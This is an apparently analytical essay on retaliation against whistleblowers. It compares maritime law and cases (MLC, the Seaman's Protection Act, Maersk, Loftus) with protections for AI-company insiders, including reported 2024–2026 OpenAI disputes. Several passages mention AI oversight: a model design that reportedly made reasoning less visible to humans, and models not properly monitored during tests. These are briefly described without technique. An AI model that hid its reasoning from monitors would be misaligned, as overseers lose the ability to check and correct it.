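Seafarers who are identified as complainants depend on the law against retaliation, which the MLC calls victimisation. Retaliation at sea takes several forms, some much easier to prove than others.

### Dismissal, bad reports and lapsed contracts

The most direct form of retaliation is to dismiss the complainant and put them ashore. Seafarers live on the ship, so a dismissed seafarer loses their job and housing on the same day and may have to fly home from a country where they know nobody.

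A company can also make life on board unpleasant. Devendra Gummala, a photographer on a Carnival cruise ship, reported safety problems through the company's website in late 2013. Human resources told him that the investigation could not succeed if he stayed anonymous. According to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Gummala v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2022), his whole department then learned of the complaints, managers threatened him, and he was kept apart from his team. Carnival dismissed him in June 2014, citing a bad performance review. A bad review can harm a seafarer long after the voyage, because the office that decides on the next contract has often never seen them work.

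Many seafarers work on contracts of a few months, then go home and wait for an agency to offer them another ship. An owner who wants to get rid of a seafarer who complained can let the contract run out. This is the hardest form of retaliation to prove. The seafarer usually has no right to another contract and gets no dismissal letter, so there is no stated reason to challenge. The real reason may also be that the owner has fewer ships that season or has found a cheaper crew. It may not be clear when the retaliation happened, which matters if the law sets a deadline for claims.

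Suppose an agency normally offers a new contract to 80% of its seafarers. One complainant who hears nothing could easily be among the other 20%. But if ten seafarers complain and eight hear nothing, the probability of a result at least that bad by chance is about 1 in 13,000, assuming the complainants were otherwise typical and the decisions independent. A regulator with the agency's records could see this pattern, but none of the eight seafarers could see it from their own case alone.

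Blacklisting means keeping or sharing the names of people who complained so that they are not hired again. A seafarer who complained about one employer can then be refused work by many, and may never see the list.

### Who can enforce the MLC's bans

Regulation 5.1.5 of the MLC requires flag states to prohibit and penalise victimisation of seafarers who file complaints. Standard A5.1.5 defines victimisation as any adverse action, by any person, against a seafarer for making a complaint that was not manifestly vexatious or malicious. The definition is broad enough to cover letting a contract lapse, and it protects seafarers whose complaints turn out to be wrong. But the convention doesn't specify who must prove the reason for the action, or how much compensation the seafarer should get.

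The flag state is mainly responsible for enforcement, and it may be far from both the seafarer and the owner's office. A port state can detain a ship over serious retaliation, but this helps a seafarer who is still on board much more than one whose contract lapsed three months later.

Standard A1.4 deals with blacklists. As The Mission to Seafarers quotes it, governments must forbid recruitment agencies on their territory to use "means, mechanisms or lists" intended to keep qualified seafarers out of work. The labour-supply state enforces this ban, and it can threaten private agencies' business because it also licenses or certifies them. The ban is aimed at agencies, so a seafarer on a shipowner's own list of people not to rehire must rely on Standard A5.1.5 and the flag state.

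Since 2010, the law on overseas workers in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of crew, has made it a crime to influence anyone not to hire a worker who has joined or contacted a union. A seafarer who complained to a port official without involving a union would need another legal basis for protection.

Philippine regulators have not always taken the crew's side. In Vir-Jen Shipping v. NLRC, the crew of a tanker bound for Australia, where the ITF was active, asked for more pay. The manning agency agreed to a smaller rise, then got permission from the National Seamen Board, the regulator at the time, to cancel the contracts, and sent the crew home. The Board ruled for the agency, but a labour tribunal reversed the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court reconsidered its own earlier ruling and found for the crew. The case was about wages and dismissal, so it is only indirect evidence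 on blacklisting. But it illustrates a conflict of interest, because a labour-supply state wants both to protect its seafarers and to keep foreign owners hiring them.

### Why many seafarers stay silent

The best evidence on why seafarers don't complain comes from interviews. For *Indian Seafarers' Experiences of Ill-Treatment Onboard Ships*, Dutt (2015) interviewed seafarers of all ranks, as well as managers, at one multinational and one Indian company, using questions based on a standard questionnaire about negative treatment at work. Most of the seafarers who had been ill-treated said nothing, although grievance procedures and unions were available. They feared being blacklisted and feared for their jobs, promotion prospects and finances. Some spoke up and found that the company moved people around without changing anything important.

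Interviews at two companies cannot show how common blacklists are, and complaining about ill-treatment by a superior is different from reporting a defective lifeboat. But fear of being blacklisted can keep a crew quiet even if no blacklist exists.

Surveys reach more people but are harder to interpret. The SRI survey on accident inquiries drew 3,480 completed questionnaires in eight languages, according to Seatrade Maritime News. Respondents' reasons for not wanting to cooperate included fear of harm to their employment and distrust of the authorities, and more than 85% were worried about criminal charges. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of this reluctance employers caused.

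The same caution applies to the finding that only one in five seafarers who were asked to pay an illegal recruitment fee reported it. Many of them did not know that the fee was illegal, according to IHRB's *Research finds almost a third of seafarers have been asked to pay* (2024). But one respondent said that people who refused to pay a manager at the manning agency waited a long time for their next ship. An agency could treat someone who complained the same way.

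Agencies can also gain power over seafarers by keeping their documents. In The Mission to Seafarers' survey of a convenience sample of 210 people, 29% said that a company or agent had withheld some of their documents during recruitment, usually both their passport and their seaman's book. Without those papers, a seafarer can't easily take a job elsewhere, even if they haven't been blacklisted.

### The US Seaman's Protection Act

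The United States is outside the MLC but has its own detailed law against retaliation. Congress passed the Seaman's Protection Act in 1984, after a court held that ordinary workplace safety law did not protect a Texaco seaman who had lost his job for telephoning the Coast Guard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates complaints under the Act, recounts this history in *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provision* (2016).

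The Act protects seafarers who in good faith report, or are about to report, a suspected breach of maritime safety law to the Coast Guard or another federal agency. It also protects people who testify, report injuries, help safety investigators or record their hours accurately. The last protection matters because crews often adjust their recorded hours.

Seafarers may also refuse dangerous work, but only if they first asked the employer to correct the danger and the employer did not. The US Department of Labor's text of the *Seaman's Protection Act, 46 U.S.C. §2114 (SPA)* has no such condition for reports to the Coast Guard.

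Coverage depends on the ship, not the worker's nationality. Under OSHA's *Definitions*, a seaman is anyone who works in any capacity on a US-flag ship, or on a foreign-flag ship owned by a US citizen, except members of the armed forces. Former seafarers and job applicants also count. A company counts as a citizen if it is incorporated in the United States, has its main place of business there or has mostly American shareholders.

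To win, a seafarer must show on the balance of probabilities that they made a protected report, that the employer knew about it, that the employer then acted against them, and that the report was a contributing factor in that action. A contributing factor need only have played some part in the decision. The employer can still defeat the claim by proving with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the seafarer's, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

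Suppose an owner dismisses a mate who kept a poor log and also called the Coast Guard. Under the Seaman's Protection Act, the mate has to prove only that the call played a part in the dismissal. The owner then has to prove that it would have dismissed the mate over the log alone. Under a stricter test of causation, the mate would have to prove that the owner would not have done so. The Act's rule helps the mate a lot because the evidence about the owner's reasons is mostly in the owner's files.

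The seafarer must complain within 180 days. OSHA is supposed to finish its investigation within 60 days and can order reinstatement, which takes effect even if the employer objects. Other remedies include back pay with interest, compensation for distress, legal costs and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. If the Department of Labor has made no final decision after 210 days, the seafarer can usually take the case to federal court.

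Few cases reach a hearing. The US Department of Labor lists 31 that have come before its judges since 2012. At least ten were settled, and judges awarded money in at least three. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Maersk case, and it excludes complaints that ended at OSHA, so it is weak evidence of how often retaliation happens. But it suggests that seafarers rarely pursue this remedy to the end.

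### Maersk's rule that crew tell the company first

On 29 December 2020 a chief mate on the Safmarine Mafadi, a US-flag container ship, reported safety problems to the Coast Guard. They included faulty lifeboat gear, a broken emergency fire pump, flooding in the cargo holds and drinking on board. Inspectors boarded that evening and found a substantial leak in the fire main, a cracked safety rail and lifeboat blocks that needed replacing. After the inspection, the captain suspended the chief mate and ordered him off the ship.

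Maersk Line Limited, the American subsidiary of the Danish shipping group, dismissed a seafarer in March 2021. OSHA's findings letter, which a maritime website reposted as *Maersk Line, Limited Receives OSHA Beat-Down!*, quotes the company policy he had broken, which allowed crew to report to the Coast Guard only "after discussing the issue" with three groups of company staff. A Maersk vice president confirmed that the policy also required crew to give the company time to fix the problem.

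The contributing-factor test was easy to meet because Maersk had mentioned the report in the dismissal letter. Maersk argued that the international safety management code required internal reporting, that the seafarer had performed poorly, and that the Coast Guard had let the ship sail. It also relied on an arbitrator's finding that he had not reported in good faith. OSHA replied that a seafarer needs only a reasonable belief that the information is true. It considered his mixed performance record, which included recent praise, and did not find clear and convincing evidence that Maersk would have dismissed him anyway.

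In July 2023 OSHA ordered the company to reinstate him, promote him to master and change the policy. It also ordered the company to pay $457,759 in back pay, interest and compensation, including $372,597 in back pay and $50,000 for distress and financial hardship. The company also had to pay the maximum $250,000 in punitive damages (OSHA, *US Department of Labor finds Maersk Line Limited retaliated against seaman who*, 2023).

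The order was preliminary. Maersk challenged it at a three-day hearing in June 2024, and the two sides then settled. The US Department of Labor (2024) announced on 25 July that Maersk would drop the company-first rule, train its supervisors and compensate the seaman, without admitting a violation. The announcement does not state the amount of compensation, which may differ from the $707,759 in the original order.

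The chief mate filed his complaint 175 days after the suspension, five days before the deadline. OSHA's investigation, which should have taken 60 days, then took more than two years. Even so, the policy change affected far more people than the compensation did, because the company employed about 700 American mariners.

### Loftus v. Horizon Lines

John Loftus was master of the Horizon Trader, a US-flag container ship. In October 2011 he told the Coast Guard and the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspects ships on the Coast Guard's behalf, about repeated electrical fires and other dangers. He said he had been asking the company to fix the equipment for ten years. The Coast Guard condemned much of it. Loftus complained again in 2012 and 2013.

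In March 2013 a swinging door badly injured the chief mate, whom Loftus had sent on deck to secure rubbish bins before a storm. Loftus later asked the Coast Guard whether a master should have to carry out drug tests after two days without sleep, as Horizon had insisted. At a meeting in April, a manager told him to contact Horizon before contacting regulators, so that the company would look as if it knew what it was doing. In May Horizon removed him as master, blaming his judgement over the accident. He refused its offer of work as a chief mate and left.

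OSHA dismissed Loftus's complaint in 2014 because an arbitrator had already ruled for the company. He appealed to a Labor Department judge and won. In *Loftus v. Horizon Lines, Inc* (2016), the US Department of Labor treated the demotion as a dismissal because a reasonable person in his position would have felt forced to resign. The judge awarded $655,198.90 in back pay and severance, $10,000 for distress and $225,000 in punitive damages, plus interest and legal costs.

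This case tested the employer's defence more severely than Maersk's did, because a man really had been hurt, so Horizon had a plausible innocent explanation. Horizon's letter to Loftus referred to exceptionally bad weather, but the evidence showed that the weather was moderate at the time of the accident, and Horizon's investigation was superficial. The US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board upheld the whole award on 24 May 2018 (*Administrative Review Board Decisions*, 2018), and the department's case list shows no further appeal. gCaptain put the judgment at $1.1 million, but the original order totals about $890,000. Interest and legal fees probably explain the difference.

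Loftus had waited almost five years. He had looked for other work without success, visiting nine drilling companies in Houston and paying about $6,000 for a course. The judge noted how quickly news spreads in the small US-flag industry, but he refused to award future earnings because Horizon had since closed and Loftus, who had Parkinson's disease, had no medical evidence of how long he could keep working.

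### The same complaint on a foreign-flag ship

If the Maersk chief mate had made the same report from a Liberian-flagged ship in an American port, the Coast Guard could still have inspected the lifeboats and detained the ship. But his protection from dismissal would have depended on who owned the ship.

| | US-flag ship | Foreign flag, US-based owner | Foreign flag, foreign owner |
|---|---|---|---|
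| Who hears the retaliation claim | Labor Department | Labor Department | The flag state, or perhaps a court in the seafarer's home country |
| What the seafarer must prove | The report was a contributing factor | The same | Depends on national law |
| Likely remedy | Reinstatement, back pay and up to $250,000 in punitive damages | The same | Perhaps only pay for the rest of the contract |
| Protection when applying for the next job | Yes, on ships the Act covers | The same | MLC ban on agency blacklists, if the labour-supply state enforces it |

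Compensation can differ greatly between countries. In the Philippines, a seafarer wrongly dismissed mid-contract can claim pay for the rest of the contract. On a hypothetical salary of $10,000 a month, with two months left, that comes to $20,000. In the Maersk case, OSHA in the United States calculated back pay over more than two years and included the promotion it thought the chief mate would have received.

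The Act did not cover Gummala because Carnival Corporation, though headquartered in Florida, was incorporated in Panama, which made it a foreign owner under the Labor Department's rule at the time of his dismissal. The department widened the rule in 2016 to include cases like his. In March 2022, nearly eight years after his dismissal, the Eleventh Circuit held that the new rule did not apply to earlier events, and nobody ever decided whether Carnival had retaliated.

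### Internal-first rules in AI companies

A warning can sensibly go to the company first, because the company can usually repair a lifeboat hook or rerun a doubtful test sooner than a regulator can. In the London case, the release team might even be right that the test is faulty. OSHA stated in its order against Maersk that it did not mean to discourage internal reports, and it only barred the company from making them compulsory.

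AI rules should make the same distinction. A developer could ask insiders to report to it first and try to earn their trust, but a policy that punishes them for going straight to an authority should be void. Otherwise the company can dismiss someone for breaking procedure even if the report was true. Requiring insiders to notify the company first also tells it who is about to report and gives it time to alter the evidence before an official asks for it.

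The Seaman's Protection Act's separate rule on refusing work may also be useful. An engineer who refuses to switch off a monitoring system is stopping the company's work, which a report to a regulator doesn't do by itself, so it seems fair to expect the engineer to explain the danger to a manager first.

The law should also protect internal reports. The judge in Loftus's case counted an internal complaint as protected partly because Loftus had threatened to go to the authorities. An insider who trusts the company enough to make no threat should not have a weaker claim. Britain also sets extra conditions for reports to a foreign regulator. The London evaluator has already told the release team, but a colleague who went straight to the EU's AI Office could lose protection.

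### Future employers

Frontier AI is also a small industry where news spreads quickly. Winning a case can make matters worse, because the judge's decision can identify the complainant. The Labor Department leaves complainants' names out of its announcements, but anyone who searches for Loftus's name can find the decision in his case, Loftus v. Horizon Lines.

AI laws should therefore cover job applicants, as the Seaman's Protection Act and the EU's Whistleblower Directive do. The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention applicants. A former employee could sue their old company for giving a vindictive reference, but might have no claim against a new company that turned them down because of that reference.

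Even if the protection covered job applicants, a rejected applicant would still have to show that the new company knew about the earlier disclosure. The rejection itself would be weak evidence of this, because companies often reject good candidates. The contributing-factor test helps only once there is some evidence of knowledge, such as an email or a note of a telephone call.

A blacklist ban like the MLC's would let a regulator act without waiting for an applicant to find that evidence. It should cover developers as well as recruitment agencies and contractors, since developers do much of their own hiring. It should also cover a contractor that lets an assignment lapse after a disclosure, as could happen to the evaluator in the contractor variant. Officials could then compare renewal rates for people who made disclosures with their colleagues' rates, although a handful of cases a year might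 be too few to prove much. In shipping, the country where the agency operates has to enforce the ban. For AI, that would be the country where the recruiter or hiring office is located, even if the insider made the disclosure somewhere else.

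## Dismissals, equity and silence agreements at AI companies

A shipowner's power over a seafarer who complains comes mostly from controlling the seafarer's current contract, next contract and reference. AI companies have more ways to penalise an insider, because they usually pay staff partly in shares, require them to sign confidentiality agreements and sponsor many of their visas.

### How a company can penalise an insider

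For a senior researcher, dismissal often costs more in shares than in salary. Shares vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years, and someone who leaves early loses those that have not vested. If a company grants a researcher $4 million of shares that vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years and dismisses them after 18 months, the researcher keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. The company usually needs no finding of misconduct, because vesting stops when the job ends. At a private company, staff may also be unable to sell the shares they keep, except in sales that the company organises.

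A confidentiality agreement forbids an insider from revealing company information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. A company that sues over either may well lose, but the insider has to pay lawyers long before a judge decides.

Dismissal also limits how long workers on sponsored visas can stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Britain usually cuts a sponsored skilled worker's permission to 60 days. By contrast, OSHA took more than two years to reach its first order in the Maersk case. A dismissed researcher can pursue a claim from abroad, but reinstatement is worth much less to someone who needs a new visa to accept it.

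Other employers may turn the insider away too, since news of a dismissal can reach them without any blacklist.

The table shows how far each penalty could reach the London evaluator from California.

| Penalty | Who controls it | Does it cross the border? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The UK subsidiary, perhaps on instructions from California | The decision does, but British law governs its effect |
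| Loss of shares | The Californian parent, under its own share plan | Yes; the plan will probably name an American state's law |
| Silence agreements | Whichever company signed them | Mostly, though local law can void some terms |
| Legal costs | Both sides' lawyers | Yes, and the evaluator may need lawyers in two countries |
| Loss of the visa | The British government, once the subsidiary reports that the job has ended | No, but a manager in California can set it off |
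| Exclusion from the industry | Other employers | Yes, with no paperwork |

The shares are perhaps the hardest part for a British tribunal to deal with. It can include them in the evaluator's loss, but they are shares in a foreign company and may have no market price, and the parent company would dispute the tribunal's valuation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper saw the document, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced her description. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo's stake was worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor.

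OpenAI reversed its position within days of Piper's report in May 2024. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause. The company released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and complained that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism is fair, but people still bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have given many. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wanted companies to provide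 an anonymous reporting route, to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

Anonymous insiders also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. They alleged, among other things, that employees needed the company's consent before giving information to federal officials, a stricter condition than Maersk's company-first rule. Five senators then asked Altman about the agreements, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports.

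### What has changed since

Some contracts have improved. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI's reversal removed the threat to vested shares. But both changes began as company promises, and neither covers the disclosure of confidential information.

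SB 53 now bars large developers from using contracts or internal rules to stop safety staff from making the disclosures it protects. Gantt considers this important because a broad non-disclosure agreement could otherwise override the statute's protections. Britain has had a similar rule since 1999, which voids a term in any agreement to the extent that it purports to prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure.

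These rules do little to protect unvested shares. A company can still dismiss an insider and let the remaining shares lapse, and the insider can recover their value only by winning a retaliation claim or negotiating a settlement. A company can also keep the insider on but grant no new shares the following year, which is much like letting a seafarer's contract lapse.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

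The 2026 dispute at OpenAI was over what current staff may share with outsiders. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's new Astra model. The model's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's response. The company treated the article as a possible leak of design details and looked for its source. That month its security team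 called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing model design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and praised their "willingness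 to speak up".

The researchers had published a four-page letter the day before, denying that they had leaked to The Information or had any improper dealings with METR. Chan reports that the letter said Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to host outside auditors. They feared the company would use their dismissals to end or restrict METR's access.

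Each of them described a different conversation about the reasons:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it.

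*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing the company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a promise to admit evaluators doesn't entitle every employee to choose what evaluators see. Companies are more likely to open their records to outsiders if they can control how the information is shared. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security, since police had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

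The main factual question is what the three sent. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. People use that setting for innocent reasons as well as to hide leaks. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained confidential information. Wang's account should be easier to check, because an IT department would normally keep a record of her request.

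### The letter from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Finally, they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

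According to Constantin, the letter also alleges, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, dated 31 August, did not mention those warnings. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) had already called that reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested.

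OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the October letter, and none of the three is publicly known to have brought a legal claim. Neither fact means much yet, because the company may have replied privately and Californian law gives employees at least a year to bring most retaliation claims. Many employment contracts in the technology industry also require private arbitration, where a claim can proceed without becoming public. From January the Democrats will control House committees, which can subpoena documents instead of requesting them.

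### Two earlier dismissals

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Two earlier cases may be relevant, though she may not have meant either.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal, an account the blogger thezvi went through in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

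In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

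OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety for each of these dismissals, and the people it dismissed had all argued for more caution. OpenAI may be finding pretexts, but the pattern could also arise by chance at a company where many employees raise concerns and some of them also break rules. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated staff who committed similar breaches but had never raised a safety concern.

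### The October dismissals under Californian law

If all three researchers worked in California, Korbak and Balesni would probably count as safety staff under SB 53. It is less certain that Wang, a programme manager, would.

A claim would first need a protected disclosure. Arguing inside the company that models should remain easy to monitor is probably too general to qualify under SB 53. A warning to a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, or that developers were losing control of a particular model, would be a much stronger basis. Public accounts of the case do not show whether any of the three gave such a warning.

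A bigger obstacle is that neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a report to METR or Greenblatt, because they are neither public authorities nor OpenAI managers. Section 1102.5 expressly covers reports that employees make as part of their jobs, which helps people whose work is finding dangers, but only if the report goes to a recipient listed in the section. Korbak and Balesni could therefore lose even if they are right about why OpenAI dismissed them. To win under these statutes, they would need to show that warnings to managers also contributed to their dismissal.

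Gantt points out that an employee may also be able to sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed separately from the whistleblower statutes. The researchers could argue that under SB 53, developers are expected to describe how they use outside assessors, so punishing staff for helping an assessor undermines a public policy. That argument would be new, and weaker for an informal chat than for Korbak's official contact with METR.

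If the researchers established a protected disclosure, the burden of proof would favour them. Both Californian statutes use the contributing-factor test and set the same high standard for the employer's defence as the Seaman's Protection Act. OpenAI could cite the leak inquiry, its written policies and the chats, while the researchers could cite the lack of written reasons and their well-known campaign for openness. The three different explanations would help them only a little, because each researcher could have broken a different rule.

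California restricts an employer's power to demand access to personal accounts and messages, except when the employer reasonably believes them relevant to a misconduct investigation. Even if the phone checks were unlawful, that would not make the dismissals retaliation. An unlawful search might matter more to other insiders, because a phone that contains a chat with an outside researcher could also contain one with a regulator or a lawyer.

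### The same dismissals in London or Dublin

An employee in London would have a wider choice of recipients. The Employment Rights Act treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the worker used a procedure that the employer had authorised. If OpenAI had authorised Korbak to discuss its safety failures with METR, his reports could qualify, though they probably would not in California. Informal messages to Greenblatt would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

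Proving the motive would be harder in London. In a dismissal claim, the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor. Employees with less than two years' service must also prove that reason themselves, while for those with longer service, the employer has to show why it dismissed them. Britain will reduce the two-year period to six months in January 2027.

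British courts also let employers separate what a worker disclosed from how the worker behaved while disclosing it. In Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022), the bank's head of financial audit raised concerns about a legal document and offended the head of legal by questioning her professional awareness. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the bank had dismissed the auditor for her conduct towards a colleague, not for her disclosures. An employer that objects to "the way" somebody communicated with an evaluator would cite that case. The employee would answer that nobody can report a danger to an evaluator without communicating, and that a tribunal should closely examine any complaint about how the employee did so.

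Dublin would probably be the best place of the three to bring the claim. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, which implements the EU directive, covers dangers to health and safety as well as breaches of law. Once a worker shows that they made a protected disclosure and suffered for it, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Messages to a private researcher would still have to meet extra conditions, much as in Britain.

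| | California | London | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised reports to an evaluator such as METR | Probably not protected | May count as a report to the employer | Depends on the procedure and the Act's conditions |
| Informal messages to an outside researcher | Not protected | Only under stricter conditions | Only under stricter conditions |
| Link needed between disclosure and dismissal | Contributing factor | Only or main reason | Presumed, unless the employer proves otherwise |
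| Fast relief | A court may order temporary relief | Application within seven days to keep pay going | Application within 21 days for similar relief |

The seven-day limit in London is very short for someone who has just lost a job and may not know why. If they meet it and have a strong case, the tribunal can order the employer to keep paying them until the hearing, which reduces the pressure to accept a low settlement. It is much less clear whether such an order would also preserve a sponsored visa.

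Visa dependence also differs between Dublin and London. A French researcher needs a visa to work in London but no permit to work in Dublin, while an Irish citizen can work freely in both. In either city, an employer searching an employee's personal phone must comply with data protection law. Consent may not be valid if the employee gave it for fear of losing the job.

All this assumes the employee really worked in London or Dublin for a local subsidiary. Even then, if their unvested shares were worth several times their salary, the largest part of the loss would depend on a contract with the American parent.

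### Whether other staff have gone quiet

The three researchers wrote that current employees had become "afraid to speak" and that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They know the company well and presumably still have friends there, but they have an interest in portraying their dismissals as harmful.

The other evidence on whether staff stay silent is mixed. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies expressed worry about their employers' approach, but the survey doesn't show whether they kept that worry to themselves. Many staff signed the July 2026 open letter calling for a slowdown, though that was before the October dismissals. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring were evidently willing to speak internally, but the executives reportedly heard the warning and carried on.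 This suggests that some staff may stay silent because they expect to be ignored.

One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far, because METR is now among OpenAI's embedded assessors. Employees may still be more careful about what they tell those assessors, especially in private messages. An assessor could check by surveying staff anonymously every few months about whether they had held anything back.

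### Compared with a lapsed contract at sea

The OpenAI researchers have several advantages over a seafarer whose agency stops offering work. OpenAI made a specific decision on a known date and has publicly defended a reason that a court could test. Emails, meeting notes and access logs probably record how the inquiry began and who decided its outcome. Much of the researchers' loss can also be calculated from their share agreements, whereas a seafarer has to estimate the value of contracts that nobody offered.

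When an AI company dismisses an employee for breaching confidentiality, the breach can be the same message as the safety warning. This makes an innocent reason for the dismissal harder to separate from the disclosure than it was in either American maritime case. Maersk's dismissal letter cited the report to the Coast Guard, and Horizon relied on an accident that had nothing to do with its captain's complaints. In an AI case, a judge would have to read the message and decide whether the employee had authority to send it, perhaps in private to protect the design of a model. Inspectors in the Maersk case, by contrast, could confirm the leaking fire main the same evening.

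An authority also cannot look for a pattern in one AI company's dismissals, as it could in a crewing agency's records, because there are too few of them. An AI evaluator who works through a contractor is in an even weaker position, because the developer can let the assignment lapse without giving a reason and the evidence about the evaluator's warning remains confidential.

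## Rewards and prosecutions for false records

An evaluator whose employer, contract and visa are all outside California may find no court there willing to hear a retaliation claim. Foreign seafarers have the same problem in the United States, but American pollution law can reward them regardless of where they work. If a ship's officers show a false record to officials in a US port, prosecutors can charge the company, and the court can pay whoever exposed the fraud. The law is meant to prevent oil pollution and does not cover wages or working conditions, so a seafarer who exposes falsified hours-of-rest records earns no reward under it.

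### How a false logbook becomes an American crime

Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the crew may pump it overboard only after a separator has cut the oil content to 15 parts per million. They must log the discharge in an oil record book. Some engineers bypass the separator with a "magic pipe", or run fresh water past the oil sensor so that it gives a clean reading.

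The United States can rarely prosecute a foreign ship for an illegal discharge on the high seas, where the flag state has jurisdiction. But if the ship later calls at an American port, an officer who gives the Coast Guard a record book that omits the discharge commits an offence there. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS) puts MARPOL into American law. Its penalty clause, in the US Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018), makes a knowing breach a felony and lets the court pay up to half the fine to "the person giving information leading to conviction". The clause sets no conditions on that person's nationality, employer or contract.

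In a recent case that followed this pattern, MSC Shipmanagement and the Hong Kong owner of the container ship MSC Samira III received a combined fine of $1.75 million in September 2026. Schuler (2026), in *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*, reports that engineers had pumped oily water out through the sewage system and later tricked the sensor with fresh water. Crew members then presented the false record book in Philadelphia. According to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case*, the Coast Guard first detained the ship for three days over other faults and discovered the discharges only on a return visit later that month. Neither account mentions a tip, so inspectors may have found the fraud themselves.

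More often, somebody on board tells them. Whistleblower Network News's *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) presents a law firm's count of 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017. Courts paid 206 people more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. At least 70% of the cases came from whistleblowers outside the United States, and 3% from Americans. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result. Its count also leaves out tips that didn't lead to a prosecution, so it cannot show how likely a tip is to end in a payment.

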